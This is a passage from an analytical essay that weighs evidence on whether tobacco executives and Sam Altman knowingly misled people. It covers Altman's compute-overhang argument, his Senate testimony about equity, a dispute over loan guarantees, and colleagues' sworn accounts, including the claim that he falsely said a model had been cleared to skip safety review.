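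The inference about executives is sound as a matter of probability. If a chief executive has a 10% chance of seeing each damaging internal report, and the chances are independent, the probability that he sees none of 30 such reports over his career is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chances may not be independent, because one careful lawyer could keep all 30 from him. In that case the lawyer knows both the facts and what the company is telling the public, and the intent is the lawyer's.

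An executive could know about a report without believing it. Someone who has spent his life selling cigarettes has a strong motive to think the research inconclusive, and some of the executives probably did. It is harder to believe that the whole industry thought so for half a century, when its own scientists and lawyers had written the opposite and it kept much of their work from the public.

### Sam Altman and the chips

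Altman has argued that building powerful AI soon is safer than waiting. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI post from February 2023, he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and favoured a "slower takeoff", in which AI improves gradually enough for people to adapt. He argued that starting sooner made this more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. For example, if the first AGI needs 10,000 chips and the world has 20,000, its developers can double its computing power at once. If the world has a million, they can increase it a hundredfold, and its abilities might grow too fast for anyone to control.

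A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics thought this contradicted him, since more chips would presumably mean faster progress and a larger overhang. Altman wrote on X that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, and that this mattered for economic competitiveness. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion.

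Members of the effective altruism movement argued online about what he really believed. One thought he believes whatever is convenient for him. Another saw no need to assume dark motives or large biases, because he might think speeding up AI is morally good. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die every year, so about 7.5% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay in AI. If AI would have saved them, and the delay would cut the risk of human extinction by three percentage points, someone who counts only people now living would reject the delay, while someone who also counts all future generations would accept it.

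Others replied that most people would not accept a sizeable risk of extinction for slightly earlier benefits, and that Altman probably differs from his critics mainly in how large he thinks the risk is. That disagreement is about whether his moral view is right. The view explains his behaviour quite well, but it explains the chips better than the post. If he wants fast progress for the sake of people alive today, then the overhang was not his main reason, and he was giving readers an argument that suited them, much as Dean Ball said he had done about open-source AI.

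He may also have seen no contradiction, because new factories take years to build and chips in constant use are not an idle stock. Or he may have changed his mind, in which case it would have been helpful to say so. At least two of OpenAI's directors had also reviewed drafts of the post, so an observer can't assume that every sentence reflects his private reasoning.

On the second view, the argument and the chip plan serve one aim, because both favour OpenAI building quickly. That seems right, but someone who sincerely thinks fast progress is good for humanity would have the same aim, so more cases like this wouldn't show whether Altman is sincere or an opportunist. In May 2023 he urged senators to create an agency to license powerful AI, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". An opportunist would make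 that change as the political mood shifted, and so would someone who had become more worried about Chinese competition. A position he kept even when it hurt OpenAI could help distinguish the two. In the meantime, the fourth view offers the most practical advice, that governments should not rely on a company's published reasoning to predict what it will do.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At that first Senate hearing, on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman, under oath, said no. He said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy, apparently surprised, told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

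Later that year OpenAI stated on its web page about its structure that Altman did not hold equity "directly", a qualification he had left out. According to the page, his only interest was through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, that had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time.

His answer was true on the strictest reading, because an investor in a fund does not own the shares the fund holds. Grice's test of whether a speaker can take back an implication supports this reading, but the case is borderline, because "I have no equity in OpenAI, apart from a little through an old fund" sounds like a correction to some people and a natural clarification to others. The senators would reasonably have concluded that he stood to gain nothing if OpenAI became more valuable, and that was false, though perhaps not by much.

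The presumption of error works fairly well here. A small holding in an old fund is easy to forget, or to consider not worth mentioning to a senator asking about salary. Somebody trying to hide the holding would also be unlikely to let his company publish it within months. But the omission flattered Altman, who often presented his lack of equity as evidence that he was not in it for the money, and a line on a website is a poor way to correct sworn testimony. A note showing that his lawyers had raised the fund before the hearing would be stronger evidence of intent than the size of the stake.

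Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, said in 2024 that he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was a temporary way to set up the fund quickly and that Altman had no financial interest in it. The company later changed the fund's ownership. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that he had personal stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. OpenAI said he had disclosed them and followed its conflict-of-interest rules. Those holdings may well matter more to his incentives than the Y Combinator fund, but his literal denial did not cover them.

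A later dispute was about whether Altman had lied about seeking government loan guarantees. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing. After an outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman’s pants are totally on fire*, called this a direct lie to the public, because OpenAI had asked the White House a week earlier to consider loan guarantees. But Altman's post also said that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, and the company's letter proposed them for manufacturers in the supply chain. Anyone who read the whole post could see the distinction, though it is fair to ask how many people did. Guarantees for suppliers could also help OpenAI pay for the same data centres by making chips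 and electrical equipment cheaper.

### Testimony from Altman's colleagues

The directors who dismissed Altman said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI's new board then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about safety or the company's statements to investors. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Altman said at the time that he should have handled a dispute with one director "with more grace and care".

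More detail came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought over its move away from its non-profit origins. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist. He confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Marcus thinks the deposition should convince anyone still in doubt.

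The witnesses' accounts are less decisive than that because they overlap. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had believed some second-hand stories without checking them with the people concerned, and said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Murati's own testimony, which appeared the following year, was therefore only partly new evidence. Suppose an observer starts at odds of 1:4 that Altman habitually deceived colleagues, and thinks either witness alone would multiply those odds by four. Treating the two as independent gives odds of 4:1, or 80%. If Sutskever's account adds only a factor of 1.5 once Murati's is counted, the odds are 1.5:1, or 60%. Toner's complaints overlap less with the other two accounts because they concern her own dealings with Altman as a director.

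Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked in a video deposition whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The journalist Keach Hagey had earlier reported that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

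This dispute is a better test than a general accusation because other people know whether the conversation happened. Altman may have misremembered or misunderstood something the lawyer told him. He may have wanted the model released and taken a maybe for a yes. Or he may have invented the clearance, expecting Murati not to check, though he should have known she easily could. Her answer shows what she thought. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to be harsh, but she was under oath, and her account matches one that had circulated before the trial.

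In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict favors Altman on Musk's claims about the company's direction, but it does not clear him of misleading Murati. Her testimony also could not show that he had wronged Musk.

An observer who presumes error can find an innocent explanation for each episode, but now needs many such explanations. An observer who looks for a motive will notice that the disputed statements tend to help Altman, but most of them come from his critics, who had no reason to collect true statements that were inconvenient for him. The safety-board incident could change either observer's mind. Messages between Altman and the lawyer from the week of their conversation would show whether there was anything he could have misunderstood. Even without those messages, OpenAI could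 prevent a repeat by requiring its lawyers to put any exemption from safety review in writing and send it directly to the board.
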